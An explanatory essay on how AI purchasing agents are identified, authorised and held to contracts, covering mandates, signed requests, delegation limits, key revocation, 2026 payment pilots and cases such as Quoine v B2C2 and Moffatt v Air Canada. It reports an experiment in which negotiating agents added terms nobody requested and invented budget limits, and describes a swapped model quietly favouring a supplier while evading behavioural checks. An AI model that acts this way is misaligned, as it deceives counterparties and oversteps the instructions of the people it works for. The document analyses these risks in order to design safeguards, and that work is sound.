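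The behavioural record is supposed to fill this gap. Over a window of, say, 30 days, it measures things like response time, the share of requests that the agent refuses and the average size of its trades. The check fails if, for at least one measure *a*,

|observed(*a*) − baseline(*a*)| > tolerance(*a*)

In one of their examples, the developer has declared that an agent responds in under 200 milliseconds, but its recorded response time is 220 milliseconds. This counts as a mismatch. Someone may have swapped the model, but it is equally possible that the server was busy.

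Ramil and colleagues prove that the check catches a swap if and only if the swap pushes at least one measure past its tolerance. This follows almost directly from how they define the check. The proof doesn't show whether harmful swaps usually change these measures, which is an empirical question. A replacement model that quietly favours one supplier could match the original's speed and refusal rate. Adding measures or tightening the tolerances would catch more swaps, but tighter tolerances would also produce more false alarms.

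An agent's average behaviour over a month can be steady even when its individual answers vary. Otsuka and colleagues therefore go too far when they reject behavioural fingerprinting on the grounds that agents are too unpredictable. But the supplier has only one order to judge by, and two agents with the same model and similar work would probably have similar averages. Fingerprinting is therefore more promising as a way for operators and large marketplaces to notice that an agent has changed than as a way to tell two agents apart.

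### The same debts after a change of government

Suppose the supplier ships the 48 parts and gives the workshop 30 days to pay. In that time, the developer updates the model, the workshop rewrites the agent's instructions and moves to another purchasing service, and someone copies the agent's key. Is it still the same agent?

Arbel and colleagues compare such cases to the Ship of Theseus, whose planks are all replaced one by one at sea. Technical designs differ on whether an agent's identity survives a change to its model. Otsuka and colleagues describe one that builds a hash of the model and its software version into the identifier, so any change to the model ends the identity. A record that lists the model version as a separate field could instead survive an update. Either design may be reasonable, but the choice between them should not decide whether the workshop has to pay its invoice.

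This problem arose with states long before it arose with software, and the leading case concerns Costa Rica. In January 1917 Federico Tinoco, the secretary of war, overthrew President Alfredo González. He held an election, adopted a new constitution and governed until August 1919, when he left for Europe. His government fell the following month. The restored government then passed a law cancelling every contract that the executive had made with private parties under Tinoco.

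Britain objected on behalf of two companies. The Royal Bank of Canada held 998,000 colones in banknotes from Tinoco's last months, and an oil company held a concession to explore half the country. Britain and Costa Rica asked William Howard Taft, the chief justice of the United States, to arbitrate. His award is in the United Nations' *Aguilar-Amory and Royal Bank of Canada claims (Great Britain v. Costa Rica)* (1923).

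Taft began from the settled rule that a state remains bound by its obligations when its government changes. Costa Rica argued that Tinoco had never been a real government, because he took power in breach of the constitution and Britain had refused to recognize him. Taft held that the test was whether Tinoco controlled the country. Under Tinoco the courts sat, the legislature passed laws, and no rival government operated for two years. Twenty governments had recognized him. Those that refused had mostly objected to how he came to power, so their refusal was poor evidence about whether he governed. Britain's refusal weakened its case but did not bar its claim.

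The restored government therefore could not escape Tinoco's obligations just by cancelling them. Taft then asked whether each claim would have been valid against Tinoco's own government under the law in force at the time, and both companies had difficulty meeting that test.

The bank had paid out $200,000 as Tinoco's government was collapsing. Half was for Tinoco's "expenses of representation" on his coming trip abroad, and half was for four years' advance salary and expenses for his brother as minister to Italy. Taft found that the bank knew the first payment was for Tinoco's personal support, and that everything about the second should have made it suspicious. The bank could not charge either payment to the state, although Taft awarded it a $100,000 mortgage that Costa Rica had obtained from the brother's estate. The oil concession failed because it limited the company's future taxes. Under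 Tinoco's constitution, only the two chambers of Congress sitting together could approve such a limit, and only one chamber had approved the concession.

### Which changes leave an agent's commitments standing

In the parts order, the workshop is like Costa Rica, and the agent's current model and instructions are like the government of the day. The workshop still owes €4,800 after an update, a rewritten prompt or a change of operator. Likewise, if the supplier's sales agent quoted €100 a part, valid for 30 days, the supplier is still bound by that quote if the agent runs on a new model the next morning.

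Taft's second step is just as useful, because it tests an old commitment against the rules that applied when the agent made it. If the mandate allowed orders of €4,800 when the agent placed the order, the workshop cannot lower the limit to €2,000 the following week and refuse to pay. If the limit was already €2,000, the order had the same defect as the oil concession, and it doesn't become valid because the workshop is still the same workshop. A supplier who knew that the parts were for an employee's private project would be in the same position as the bank.

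The case is different when a thief copies the workshop's key and places orders while the workshop's own agent is still running. Taft discussed an earlier claim over an American ship that soldiers of Miguel Miramón had seized in Mexico while Benito Juárez's government still controlled most of the country. The claim failed because Miramón had never governed Mexico. The thief likewise has no authority to commit the workshop. If the workshop has to pay for the thief's orders, it must be for another reason, such as its own carelessness with the key.

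Debts therefore stay with the principal, whether or not the software still counts as the same agent. If the workshop sold its fully configured agent to a competitor, the invoice would remain the workshop's debt.

What may not survive a change is the evidence about how the agent will behave. A marketplace rating that an agent earned under one model may say little about the next, and the supplier has good reason to want new assurances before it accepts another order:

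| Change | Orders already placed | Before the next order |
|---|---|---|
| Model update | Stand | New attestation if the change is material |
| New system prompt | Stand | New attestation if it affects what the agent may buy or how it decides |
| New operator | Stand, and the workshop still owes the money | New credential that names the new operator |
| Copied key | Stand if the agent placed them; the thief's do not count as the agent's | New key, and cancellation of the old one |

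An attestation is a signed statement about what is now running and who vouches for it. Guidance that researchers, companies and government bodies drew up after meeting in Singapore in May 2026 recommends a new attestation when an agent or its underlying model changes. It says model developers should announce material changes, such as further training or capability upgrades. It also says organisations should decide whether a credential expires, passes to someone else or requires a new authorisation when an agent outlives the user session in which someone authorised it.

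The word "material" is open to interpretation. If every edit to a prompt required a new attestation, an agent whose instructions include today's stock levels would need one every day, and counterparties would soon stop reading them. But even a small edit, such as replacing "choose the cheapest part" with "choose the fastest delivery", could double the workshop's bill. A sensible test is whether the change would have affected a counterparty's decision to deal with the agent, or the limits on those dealings.

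The supplier also depends on someone telling it when the model changes. If the operator replaces the model but keeps the same key, the next order will still carry a valid signature, and nothing in the message will show that a different model wrote it.

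## Checking who sent the agent and what it may do

Although the supplier can't tell which model wrote an order, it can check whose key signed it, which company runs the agent, and how much of the workshop's money the agent may spend. Suppose the workshop has signed a mandate that lets its purchasing agent buy machine components until 31 December, for up to €5,000 an order and €12,000 a month. The agent wants 48 parts for €4,800 from a supplier it has never dealt with. A full check takes six steps:

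1. Discovery: the purchasing agent looks up where the supplier's sales agent takes orders and how to identify itself.
2. Proof of the key: the purchasing agent signs its request, and the supplier verifies the signature.
3. Operator's credential: the supplier checks which company runs the agent and which customer the agent is buying for.
4. Mandate: the supplier compares the order with what the workshop has allowed.
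5. Decision: the supplier accepts the order, refuses it or passes it to a human.
6. Receipt: the supplier returns a signed record of the order and of the checks.

No protocol in use in late 2026 covers all six. Otsuka and colleagues compared ten standards, regulations and guidelines and found that authentication is the most mature part. Authorisation works in simple cases, but nobody has a working standard for chains of several agents.

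The workshop has just as much reason to check the supplier, because a fake sales agent could take the money and ship nothing. The steps are the same with the roles reversed.

### Finding the other agent and checking its signature

Google introduced Agent2Agent (A2A), a protocol for messages between agents, in 2025. Agents that use A2A find each other through agent cards. An agent card is a file at a known web address that gives an agent's name, its skills, where to send requests and how to log in. The supplier's card might list giving quotes and taking orders as skills.

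The supplier can sign its agent card so that others notice if someone alters it. But a fraudster can sign a card too, and Otsuka and colleagues point out that A2A leaves all decisions about identity and authorisation to other protocols. An agent card is therefore more a supplier's description of its agent than proof of identity.

The purchasing agent then must prove that it holds a particular private key. *HTTP Message Signatures for automated traffic* (Meunier and Major, 2026) specifies how software can sign the requests it sends to a website. The software lists selected parts of the request, such as the site's address and the time, in a fixed order and signs the resulting text, called the signature base. As Visa explains to developers who use the same method, the merchant rebuilds this text from the request and verifies the signature with the agent's public key. A time limit and a single-use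 number can stop an eavesdropper from resending the request.

The signature protects only what the agent put into the signature base. If that is just the web address and the time, a company that relays the supplier's web traffic could change 48 parts to 480 and the signature would still verify. The purchasing agent should therefore also sign a hash of the order.

Online shops want signed requests mainly because their fraud filters flag behaviour that isn't human. Lev Brodsky of FinteqHub, a payments company, told Daly that a purchase at 3 a.m. from a cloud server, with no sign of human browsing, looks suspicious but is routine for an agent. A signature gives the shop better evidence for judging the request than the time of purchase or the server it came from.

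### Linking the key to a company

A supplier can verify a signature without knowing who owns the key behind it. Visa's Trusted Agent Protocol, which uses the same signing method, addresses this by having the shop check the signature against Visa's registry of approved agents. The shop doesn't need to know the firm that runs the agent as long as it trusts Visa to have vetted that firm. According to VentureBeat, an approved agent also sends the shop information about whether it intends to browse or buy and whether the customer already has an account there, and it can include payment details.

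The statement that an agent intends to buy doesn't show how much its principal lets it spend. In business payments, according to Visa's *AI agents and security*, someone has to confirm that the request came from the right software, that the agent has the proper permissions, and that it acts for a legitimate, verified business.

In the parts order, the software firm runs the purchasing agent for hundreds of customers, so the credential has to name both the firm and the workshop.

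KYAPay is a token format that the payments start-up Skyfire introduced in 2025. One type of token identifies the agent and the person or business behind it, another authorises a payment, and a combined token does both. The supplier has to trust the token's issuer to have checked the identities, just as it has to trust Visa to have vetted the agents in its registry.

Letting agents register themselves is easier, but it doesn't establish who sent them. *Identity Management for Agentic AI* (South, 2025), a white paper for the OpenID Foundation, describes this problem in the Model Context Protocol (MCP), the most widely used way to connect AI models to outside tools and data. MCP allowed any program to register with a server and obtain credentials. This made it easy to connect programs and servers that had no prior relationship, but it also created large numbers of anonymous clients with valid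 credentials.

### Showing what the workshop has allowed

The oldest way to give software limited permission is OAuth, a standard that can, for example, let a travel app read a user's calendar without the user's password. In the parts order, the workshop's owner would log in to the supplier's customer portal and approve the purchasing agent, and the portal would give the agent a token for placing orders. South finds that this works well inside one organisation, or where the user is present and already has an account with the service. It works less well when an agent works across companies or runs unattended for a long time. For example, the owner would have no account with a supplier the agent had only just found.

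Many agents also use their principal's login, so the supplier's records show the owner placing an order the owner never saw. South wants "on-behalf-of" permissions to replace this practice. The token would then name the workshop as the principal and the purchasing agent as the one acting for it, so after a mistake both sides could at least agree on who placed the order.

OAuth permissions also tend to be too broad for purchasing. A token might let its holder place orders without limiting what can be bought or at what price. Otsuka and colleagues note that OAuth has no agreed way to match such permissions to what an agent can do.

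Google's Agent Payments Protocol (AP2) comes closer to the workshop's mandate. In the version Google published in September 2025, a shopper who won't be present for the purchase signs an intent mandate that sets its conditions, while a shopper who is present signs a cart mandate for exact items at an exact price. Mastercard's Verifiable Intent serves the same purpose and is compatible with AP2. According to The Paypers, it confirms that a shopper who is present approved the cart. When the agent acts alone, it gives the merchant enough information to judge whether to ask for further confirmation.

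None of these formats helps if the mandate misstates what the principal wanted. Ordinary software receives clicks and completed forms, but South points out that people instruct agents by forwarding an email thread or uploading a scanned invoice with a spoken comment. Somebody has to turn "get what we need for the repair, but keep it reasonable" into a product category and a sum in euros. If the agent does this itself, it sets the limits of its own authority, so the principal should see the category and sum before signing the mandate.

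The protocols are at very different stages:

| Protocol | Step it mainly serves | Status in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| A2A agent cards | Discovery | In use |
| Signed web requests | Proof of the key | Draft of a working group at the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF) since 1 September |
| Visa's Trusted Agent Protocol | Proof of the key and operator's credential | In use on Visa's network, including in a live pilot |
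| KYAPay | Operator's credential and payment | Skyfire's own specification |
| OAuth | Permission from one user for one service | Long-established standard |
| AP2 | Mandate | Google's published specification |
| Verifiable Intent | Mandate and receipt | Mastercard's published specification |

The IETF, which writes many of the internet's technical standards, has had a general method for signing web requests among its proposed standards since 2024. The newer draft applies that method to automated traffic. A related IETF draft, *Registry and Signature Agent card* (2026), defines the fields a signing agent uses to describe itself, so discovery may eventually work the same way for ordinary websites as for A2A agents. When Visa introduced its protocol in October 2025, it limited the first specifications to its own network but promised to align with the IETF, the OpenID Foundation and others.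 A year later, Visa had nearly 50 AI partners in production and expected the number to double within months, according to PYMNTS's *Visa Credentials Reach 5.2 Billion as Network Expands Into Agentic Commerce* (2026).

### Why the monthly limit needs a shared record

Suppose the first three steps succeed and the purchasing agent presents its mandate. The supplier verifies the workshop's signature and checks that the mandate has not expired and covers machine components. It also checks that the mandate names the key that signed the order, since otherwise a thief could attach a copy of the mandate to their own agent. The supplier then has only the two spending limits left to check. The workshop has already spent €9,000 this month.

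- Order ≤ limit per order: €4,800 ≤ €5,000, so the order passes.
- Spent this month + order ≤ monthly limit: €9,000 + €4,800 = €13,800, which is more than €12,000, so the order fails.

The supplier can do the first calculation by itself, because the €4,800 is in the order and the €5,000 is in the mandate. It can't do the second, because the €9,000 is in neither. If the workshop spent that money with three other sellers, the supplier has no record of it. The mandate can't include the running total, because the workshop signed it before the agent started spending. The purchasing agent could report the total, but then the supplier would be relying on the agent whose authority it is trying to check.

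EMVCo (2026), the body that manages the technical specifications for chip cards, proposed a solution in a draft framework on 1 September. The framework focuses on cases where a customer's instructions stay in force over time, such as recurring purchases, cumulative budgets and what happens after a sale. EMVCo argues that the companies involved in these cases may need access to a shared "state" of the customer's intent. Before, during and after a purchase, its proposed "Intent Services" would let them register, look up and update what the customer authorised. The services are meant to complement signed mandates such as Verifiable Intent, which show what the customer allowed but not how much of the allowance is left.

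If such a service covered the parts order, the workshop would register its mandate there, and every seller would report orders placed under that mandate. When the supplier asked about an order for €4,800, the service would answer no, because only €3,000 of the month's budget remains. The sales agent could then offer 30 parts for €3,000 or ask the workshop to raise the limit.

The service would have to reserve the money for a purchase as soon as it approves it, and release the money if the sale falls through. If the service only reported past spending, two copies of the purchasing agent could each order €2,000 of goods from different sellers at the same moment. Each seller would learn that the workshop had spent €9,000, calculate a new total of €11,000 and accept, bringing the workshop's spending to €13,000.

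A shared record can also put the buyer at a commercial disadvantage. If the sales agent can read that the workshop allows up to €5,000 an order, it has a reason to quote €104 a part instead of €100, which brings the bill to €4,992. The service would reveal less if it only answered yes or no when asked whether an order is within the limits. EMVCo provides for "authorised retrieval" of the data, so the buyer's exposure will depend largely on who counts as authorised and how much they see. Whoever runs the service will in any case learn a great deal about what its customers buy.

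A small business may not need any of this. If all of an agent's spending goes through one card, the bank that issued the card sees every purchase and can enforce a monthly limit by itself. PYMNTS's *FinTechs Hand AI Agents the Company Card* (2026) reports that Ramp, Mercury, Corpay and Sunrate now give agents corporate cards for paying vendors, booking travel and buying supplies. The workshop could also split its budget by signing a separate €4,000 mandate for each of three suppliers. Each supplier could then check the limit against its own books, but money set aside for one supplier would not be available for another. A shared record is most useful when an agent buys from many sellers and pays in several ways.

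The proposal is only a consultation for now, and according to PYMNTS's *EMVCo Proposes Intent Layer for Agentic Card Payments*, nobody has to adopt it. The comment period ended on 30 September. The draft covers consumers who pay by card, so it would not cover an order that a workshop pays for by bank transfer after 30 days. It also leaves out know-your-agent checks, which EMVCo may address in later publications.

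### The decision and the receipt

The protocols provide evidence, but the supplier decides what to do with it. The supplier can refuse the €4,800 order because it breaks the monthly limit, or hold the order and ask the workshop. Asking is probably better, since the order is only €1,800 over the limit and the workshop may need the parts more than it needs to stay within budget. If the signature had failed, the supplier might reasonably refuse outright, because it would have no reason to think the workshop was involved.

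If the sale goes ahead, the receipt should contain a hash of the order, an identifier for the mandate, the time, the result of each check and the supplier's signature. The supplier will need this evidence if the workshop later changes the mandate and disputes the order. A refusal should also leave a record. Otherwise, the workshop may not learn of it until the parts fail to arrive.

Verifiable Intent comes closest to such a receipt. PYMNTS's *Mastercard Unveils Open Standard to Verify AI Agent Transactions* describes it as a layer of proof that accompanies the transaction and should make disputes faster to resolve. Card disputes today often depend on whether the cardholder authorised a payment. With agents, PYMNTS expects the parties to need a fuller record of what the customer told the agent, how long the permission lasted, and whether the purchase stayed within it. Even a perfect record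 would not show that the workshop needed 48 parts, because a valid credential is not evidence that the agent did its job well.

### Passing authority from one agent to another

Suppose the owner raises the monthly limit and the order can go ahead. The purchasing agent might hand the work to a sourcing agent that another company runs, and the sourcing agent might ask a freight agent to book a truck. The haulage company would then receive a request from an agent that the workshop has never heard of, for a truck that the workshop would pay for.

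The principle that Otsuka and colleagues set out for such chains is that each hop must narrow the permitted actions and never widen them. No agent further down can then do anything that the original principal did not authorise. In the parts order, the chain might look like this:

| From | To | Permission | Limit | Expires |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Workshop | Purchasing agent | Buy components and have them delivered | €5,000 an order | 31 December |
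| Purchasing agent | Sourcing agent | Order 48 of this part and book delivery | €4,800 for parts, €150 for delivery | Friday |
| Sourcing agent | Freight agent | Book delivery of this order | €150 | Thursday |

To check the booking, the haulage company has to verify the signature on each of the three mandates, confirm that each mandate names the key that signed the next, and compare the permissions line by line. If the freight agent presents a mandate for €400, the check should fail even though the sourcing agent signed it, because the sourcing agent could authorize only €150.

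Narrowing each mandate doesn't limit how much the mandates allow in total. An agent with €3,000 left could give four helpers a mandate for €3,000 each. All four chains would pass the haulage company's test, but together the helpers could spend €12,000. To prevent this, the agent has to divide the €3,000 among them, or all four have to count their spending against the same running total. Delegation therefore raises the same problem as the monthly limit, even when every agent works for the same principal.

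OAuth handles a single hop well, but no deployed standard verifies longer chains, which Otsuka and colleagues regard as the central gap in holding agents accountable. Asking the owner to approve each hop is a poor substitute. South expects that as agents multiply, users will face thousands of such requests and start approving them by reflex. Until a standard exists, a cautious supplier could accept mandates only from the principal or an agent the principal named, and call the workshop about any longer chain.

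### Cancelling a key or a mandate

A principal also needs to be able to withdraw authority quickly. Consider an agent that makes many small purchases, at most 20 a minute and at most €50 each. Someone steals its key, the owner cancels it, and the news takes five minutes to reach every seller. The most that the thief can spend in those five minutes is

payments per minute × limit per payment × minutes until cancellation takes effect = 20 × €50 × 5 = €5,000

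The owner can reduce the most the thief can spend by lowering any of the three numbers. If the cancellation takes effect in one minute, that maximum falls to €1,000.

The calculation starts when the owner cancels the key, which may be long after the theft. If the owner cancels it an hour after the theft, the thief has 65 minutes and could spend €65,000. The bound also assumes that someone enforces the limit of 20 payments a minute across all sellers. If ten sellers each allow 20 a minute without sharing their counts, the loss could be ten times as large.

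A cumulative limit caps the loss however fast the thief works. The workshop's purchasing agent may spend up to €5,000 on one order, so a thief who placed one order a minute for five minutes could spend €25,000. If the workshop has €3,000 left under its monthly limit and every seller consults the same record, the thief cannot spend more than €3,000. This is probably the best argument for Intent Services, and it applies even to a principal who fully trusts its own agent.

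There are several ways to make cancellation faster, each with a drawback. Sellers can check the credential with the issuer before every payment, which reduces the delay almost to zero but stops all sales when the issuer's server is down. They can download a list of cancelled credentials every few minutes and accept some losses between downloads. Or the issuer can make credentials expire after a few minutes unless the agent renews them, so that a cancelled credential soon stops working without any list. South points out that long tasks may then outlast the agent's token, and that operators need a secure way to renew it without giving the agent more access than it needs. A thief who steals both the key and the means of renewal can also renew the token.

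Cancelling one mandate in a chain should cancel every mandate that depends on it. But if the workshop withdraws the purchasing agent's authority on Wednesday, the freight agent's mandate will still be unexpired and correctly signed. The haulage company will notice the withdrawal only if it checks all three mandates again.

### Two pilots in 2026

On 20 October, Visa announced a live pilot with BILL, whose software pays businesses' bills, and Billtrust, which collects payments for suppliers. Many suppliers want customers to pay through a web portal, so after a company approves an invoice, an employee still has to log in and enter the payment details. In the pilot, BILL's agent does this instead. Billtrust uses the Trusted Agent Protocol to authenticate the agent, which then pays with a token that stands in for the customer's card details. The agent doesn't need the employee's password. Radar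 Digital's *Visa, BILL and Billtrust test payments with AI agents* (2026) adds that authentication can replace the puzzles websites use to keep bots out.

Business Standard's *Visa teams up with billing firms to enable AI-driven invoice payments* (2026) says these payments are made "without the need for human authentication". This is true of the portal, but the buyer still approves the invoice and payment instructions beforehand, and according to Radar Digital the agent does not choose which invoices to pay. Suppliers keep their own rules about what they accept. The payments are real, but the companies have not disclosed how many there have been or how large they were.

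In the other pilot, the agents did more but moved no real money. Kinexys, the blockchain unit of J.P. Morgan's payments business, worked with Hyundai Card, a South Korean credit card company, on keeping an account's balance above a set level, a common task in corporate finance. A Hyundai Card agent monitored a euro account in Frankfurt and could request a currency exchange when the balance ran low. A Kinexys agent verified the Hyundai Card agent's identity and authority and checked the request against a mandate that Hyundai Card had signed. Wee Kee Toh of Kinexys told Daly that the Kinexys agent could then carry out the trade, pass it to a human or refuse it. The pilot covered most of the sequence in the parts order, including that decision.

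The Korean journalist 홍 (2026) reports in *AI 혁신 '룰 메이커' 정태영⋯현대카드, 차세대 금융거래 기술 잇단 검증* that the trades were simulated transfers between fictional foreign subsidiaries. Hyundai Card designed the scenario and the limits on the agents' authority, while Kinexys built the agents and the system that checked their identities. The test therefore shows that the sequence can work when one company builds both, but it is weak evidence that a supplier could verify an agent built by a stranger.

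In both pilots, one agent dealt with one known partner under rules the companies had agreed in advance. Neither agent chose its partner or negotiated a price. Kinexys plans to test one agent dealing with several others in a later phase, which would show whether cumulative limits work.

In an earlier transaction, the agent also chose the vendor. In July, Visa and the Chinese payments company Lianlian DigiTech used an agent called LoopXPay to buy a product sample. The Paypers reports that the agent identified what the business needed, compared suppliers, placed the order and paid for it, within spending limits the business had set. This was a single order, though, and the account of it comes from the two companies, which have an interest in the result.

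### NIST's agent identity project

Official US guidance is at an earlier stage than the pilots. The National Cybersecurity Center of Excellence (NCCoE), part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), has published a concept paper on applying existing identity standards to software agents. Otsuka and colleagues noted in April that the paper identifies five areas to work on but offers no guidance on implementation.

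In mid-November, NCCoE's *Software and SI Agent Identity and Authorization* still listed the project as soliciting comments. (The centre's website now uses "SI", for super intelligence, where the concept paper says "AI".) The centre has released a summary of the comments it received and opened an online resource hub, where it will publish material and review feedback on a rolling basis, with no deadline. It has not yet drafted a project description and is still asking whether to build a working demonstration or produce something else.

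## Working out who is bound when agents make a deal

The supplier can use a valid signature and mandate to identify whose agent sent the order, but contract law determines who has to pay for it. Nobody at the workshop or the supplier read the messages about the 48 parts, so the workshop could argue that no one agreed to the sale, an argument legislatures dealt with long before AI agents existed.

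### How two programs' messages become a contract

In the United States, the main rule is section 14 of the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, a 1999 model statute. Massachusetts General Court's *Automated transactions; contracts* gives the standard wording, which allows two parties' electronic agents to form a contract "even if no individual was aware of or reviewed" the agents' actions or the resulting terms. According to Proskauer's *Contract Law in the Age of Agentic AI*, every state except New York has adopted the act. The federal E-SIGN Act, which also applies in New York, has a similar rule.

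The uniform act treats an electronic agent as a tool. Under the act, the intention behind a contract comes from programming and using the machine, so it doesn't matter that nobody was thinking about the order when the program sent it. In one of its examples, which is similar to the parts order, a company's computer is programmed to reorder goods when stock data meets certain conditions, and it issues a purchase order in the company's name. The order counts as the company's own act, just as if an authorised employee had typed it. The step in which the law treats an agent's act as the act of a person or company is called attribution.

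The UN's trade law commission, UNCITRAL, has drafted two international texts on the subject. Article 12 of the Electronic Communications Convention, a 2005 treaty, prevents contracts between two programs, or between a program and a person, from being challenged merely because no human reviewed them. Iran was the twenty-first state to join, according to UNCITRAL's *Iran ratifies the United Nations Convention on the Use of Electronic Communications* (2025). Some member states limit the treaty's effect. Russia's declaration, published by UNCITRAL, restricts it to contracts whose parties have agreed to use it.

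The newer text is the Model Law on Automated Contracting, which UNCITRAL (2025) published with a guide for legislators. The commission adopted it in July 2024, and that December the General Assembly recommended it to all states. It has legal force only where a legislature enacts it.

| Text | Whose act is the program's message? | What if the message is unexpected? | Where it applies |
|---|---|---|---|
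| Uniform Electronic Transactions Act | The act of the person using the program as a tool | A person who makes a slip while dealing with a program can sometimes cancel; the ordinary law of mistake covers the program's own errors | Every US state except New York, and Washington, D.C. |
| Electronic Communications Convention | Article 12 has no rule on this | A person can sometimes withdraw a typing error; there is no rule for the program's own errors | 21 states after Iran joined |
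| Model Law on Automated Contracting | Whatever the parties agreed; otherwise, the act of the person who uses the system for that purpose | It is still that person's act, but an optional article may stop the other side from relying on it | Wherever a legislature enacts it |

The optional rule, Article 8 of the Model Law, starts from the principle that whoever uses an automated system in business bears the risk of what it produces. However, the other side may not rely on the result if the user could not reasonably have expected it and the other side knew, or should have known, that the user did not expect it. UNCITRAL made the article optional because some delegates thought that existing contract law already covered the problem and that a special rule might interfere with that law.

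The Model Law also separates attribution from liability. Even if the purchasing agent's order counts as the workshop's act, a court still has to decide whether a mistake or another defence releases the workshop from paying.

### Thirteen trades at 250 times the market price

The leading case on such a mistake involved Quoine, which ran a cryptocurrency exchange in Singapore. On 13 April 2017 Quoine changed several passwords but failed to update the program that placed its own buy and sell orders. That program was responsible for about 98% of the exchange's market-making trades, which keep a market supplied with offers. It could no longer receive outside prices and stopped placing new orders, so the list of open offers shrank. On 19 April the exchange's software calculated from the remaining offers that two customers might be unable to repay the ether they had borrowed, and it automatically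 bought ether on their behalf at the best price available.

The best price came from B2C2, a trading firm. Its director, Maxime Boonen, had set the firm's program to use a fallback price of 10 bitcoin per ether when there were too few offers to calculate one. The market rate was about 0.04 bitcoin. B2C2 sold 309 ether, worth about 12 bitcoin, for about 3,093 bitcoin in 13 trades. Quoine noticed the next day and reversed the trades. B2C2 sued, relying on a term on Quoine's website that made completed orders irreversible.

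In *Quoine Pte Ltd v B2C2 Ltd* (2020), the Singapore Court of Appeal held by four to one that Quoine had broken its contract with B2C2. A contract arose when one trader's program accepted an offer from another's, even though neither trader knew about it. Quoine argued that the two customers who traded with B2C2 had made a mistake. In Singapore, a mistake can undo a contract if the other side knew about it, or if the other side should have known and behaved unconscionably. Because B2C2's program had no knowledge of its own, the court had to decide what B2C2 knew.

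The majority looked at the programmer's state of mind from the time he wrote the program until the trades took place. They asked whether Boonen had known, or should have known, that only a mistaken trader would accept his fallback price, and whether he had set out to exploit such a mistake. The trial judge had found that he chose the price mainly to keep the program running and protect B2C2 if something unexpected happened. The majority also thought the customers had been mistaken about how the exchange would work, not about the terms of the trades.

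Jonathan Mance dissented, writing that computers are "outworkers, not overlords". He would have asked what an honest and reasonable trader would have thought on learning what had happened. B2C2 had in effect answered this the next morning, when Boonen emailed Quoine with the subject line "Major Quoine database breakdown". Mance thought the court should allow the trades to be reversed, because B2C2 would lose only a windfall.

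The majority's test is hard to apply to AI agents because it was designed for deterministic programs, which always give the same output for the same input. Boonen chose the number 10, so it made sense to ask why. If a purchasing agent built on a language model orders 480 parts instead of 48, nobody chose 480. Examining the operator's or developer's state of mind would rarely reveal any knowledge of the mistake, and the other side could almost always keep its windfall. Mance's test works for any program because it depends on the deal and its circumstances. Article 8 of the Model Law sets a similar test.

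His test does make contracts less certain. The majority pointed out that the traders had agreed to let their programs deal without keeping a right to review the results. That argument is strong on an exchange where thousands of later trades may depend on earlier ones, but weaker for an order of machine parts that sits in a warehouse for a day before shipping.

### A refund that a chatbot promised

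In November 2022 Jake Moffatt, whose grandmother had just died, asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about reduced bereavement fares. The chatbot replied that customers could apply within 90 days of their ticket's issue date, even if they had already travelled, but it linked to a page that said they could not apply after travelling. Moffatt bought two full-price tickets and applied for the reduction within a week, but Air Canada refused to pay.

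In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a small-claims decision from British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, the airline argued that it was not liable for information from its agents, servants or representatives, including a chatbot. Tribunal member Christopher Rivers understood this to mean that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions, which he called "a remarkable submission". He found that the chatbot was part of Air Canada's website and that customers had no reason to check one part of the site against another. The tribunal awarded Moffatt C$650.88, the difference between what he Paid and the reduced fare, plus interest and fees.

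The case gives only limited support to the idea that companies must keep their chatbots' promises. Rivers found negligent misrepresentation and did not enforce the chatbot's statement as a contract. Negligent misrepresentation requires a failure to take reasonable care, so a company that had tested its chatbot thoroughly might have a defence. Air Canada also relied on its contract terms but never gave the tribunal a copy, so the decision doesn't show whether a well-drafted disclaimer would have worked.

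If the supplier's sales agent wrongly told the workshop that it could return unused parts within 90 days, the workshop could bring the same kind of claim. A contract claim might be stronger, because a promise that forms part of the deal binds the supplier no matter how carefully it tested the agent.

### Authority when the agent is not a person

When people make deals for others, the law of agency decides whom those deals bind. Actual authority comes from what the principal tells the agent. In American law, agents have it when they reasonably believe, from what the principal has said or done, that the principal wants them to act. Apparent authority comes from what the principal leads the other side to believe. If a company's purchasing manager has ordered from the same supplier for years and the company secretly caps the manager's orders at €5,000, a larger order still binds the company,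 because the supplier had no way of knowing about the cap.

These rules assume that the agent is a person. The *Restatement of Agency*, an influential summary of American law, treats a computer program as an instrument of the person who uses it, not as an agent in the legal sense. A program can't consent to act for someone, and it is odd to make the workshop's liability depend on what software reasonably believed.

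A human agent who claims authority the principal never gave is usually liable to the other side for the resulting loss, so the supplier has someone to sue even if the principal is not liable. The AI purchasing agent has no money and no legal existence, so the supplier cannot sue it, and no one else is automatically liable in its place.

Apparent authority fits software better because it depends on the principal's conduct and the supplier's reasonable belief. But in the parts order the supplier also uses a program, so there may be no human who believed anything. UNCITRAL considered a rule for determining what a party knows or intends when it acts through an automated system. It left the question to judges, partly because contract laws differ so much.

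Treating the program as a tool generally favours the supplier. If the order is the workshop's own message, the workshop can't argue that its agent exceeded its authority. To escape the contract, it has to show a mistake that the supplier knew about or should have noticed. If agency rules apply by analogy, the workshop can also argue that the agent lacked authority.

Gervais and Nay argue in *The Phantom Agent* that an AI agent's lack of a mind matters less than it seems. They describe legal intent as a way of allocating responsibility rather than a report of what someone was thinking. In *Lucy v. Zehmer*, a 1954 Virginia case, a man who signed an agreement to sell his farm later said he had been joking. The court enforced the sale because his words and conduct had looked serious to the buyer. Companies have no minds either, yet courts routinely treat employees' knowledge and intentions as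 the company's own.

They therefore separate an agent's legal status from the attribution of its acts. In a contract case, a court can treat the purchasing agent's acts as intentional and hold the workshop to the contract without making the agent a legal person. The same conduct might not count as intentional in a criminal case, where punishment requires a guilty mind. They suggest that courts consider how independently the system acted, whether it kept pursuing its goal despite obstacles, whether its design encouraged people to rely on it, how hard its behaviour is to explain, and how risky the setting is.

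Gervais and Nay had two AI agents negotiate a software licence 100 times to see how far the agents would depart from their instructions. The agents reached agreement every time, but they added terms nobody had asked for and made up budget limits to get better prices. Human agents surprise their principals too. Gervais and Nay conclude that the results strengthen the case for binding principals, because someone who delegates discretion accepts the risk of how the agent uses it.

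This is convincing for the terms an agent negotiates. If the workshop tells its agent to get the best deal and the agent accepts an unusual delivery clause in return for a discount, the workshop should be held to the clause. It is less convincing for blunders, such as writing 480 instead of 48. That error is closer to a typing mistake than to a surprising use of discretion, so the law of mistake suits it better than the law of delegated authority.

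### An order for 480 parts

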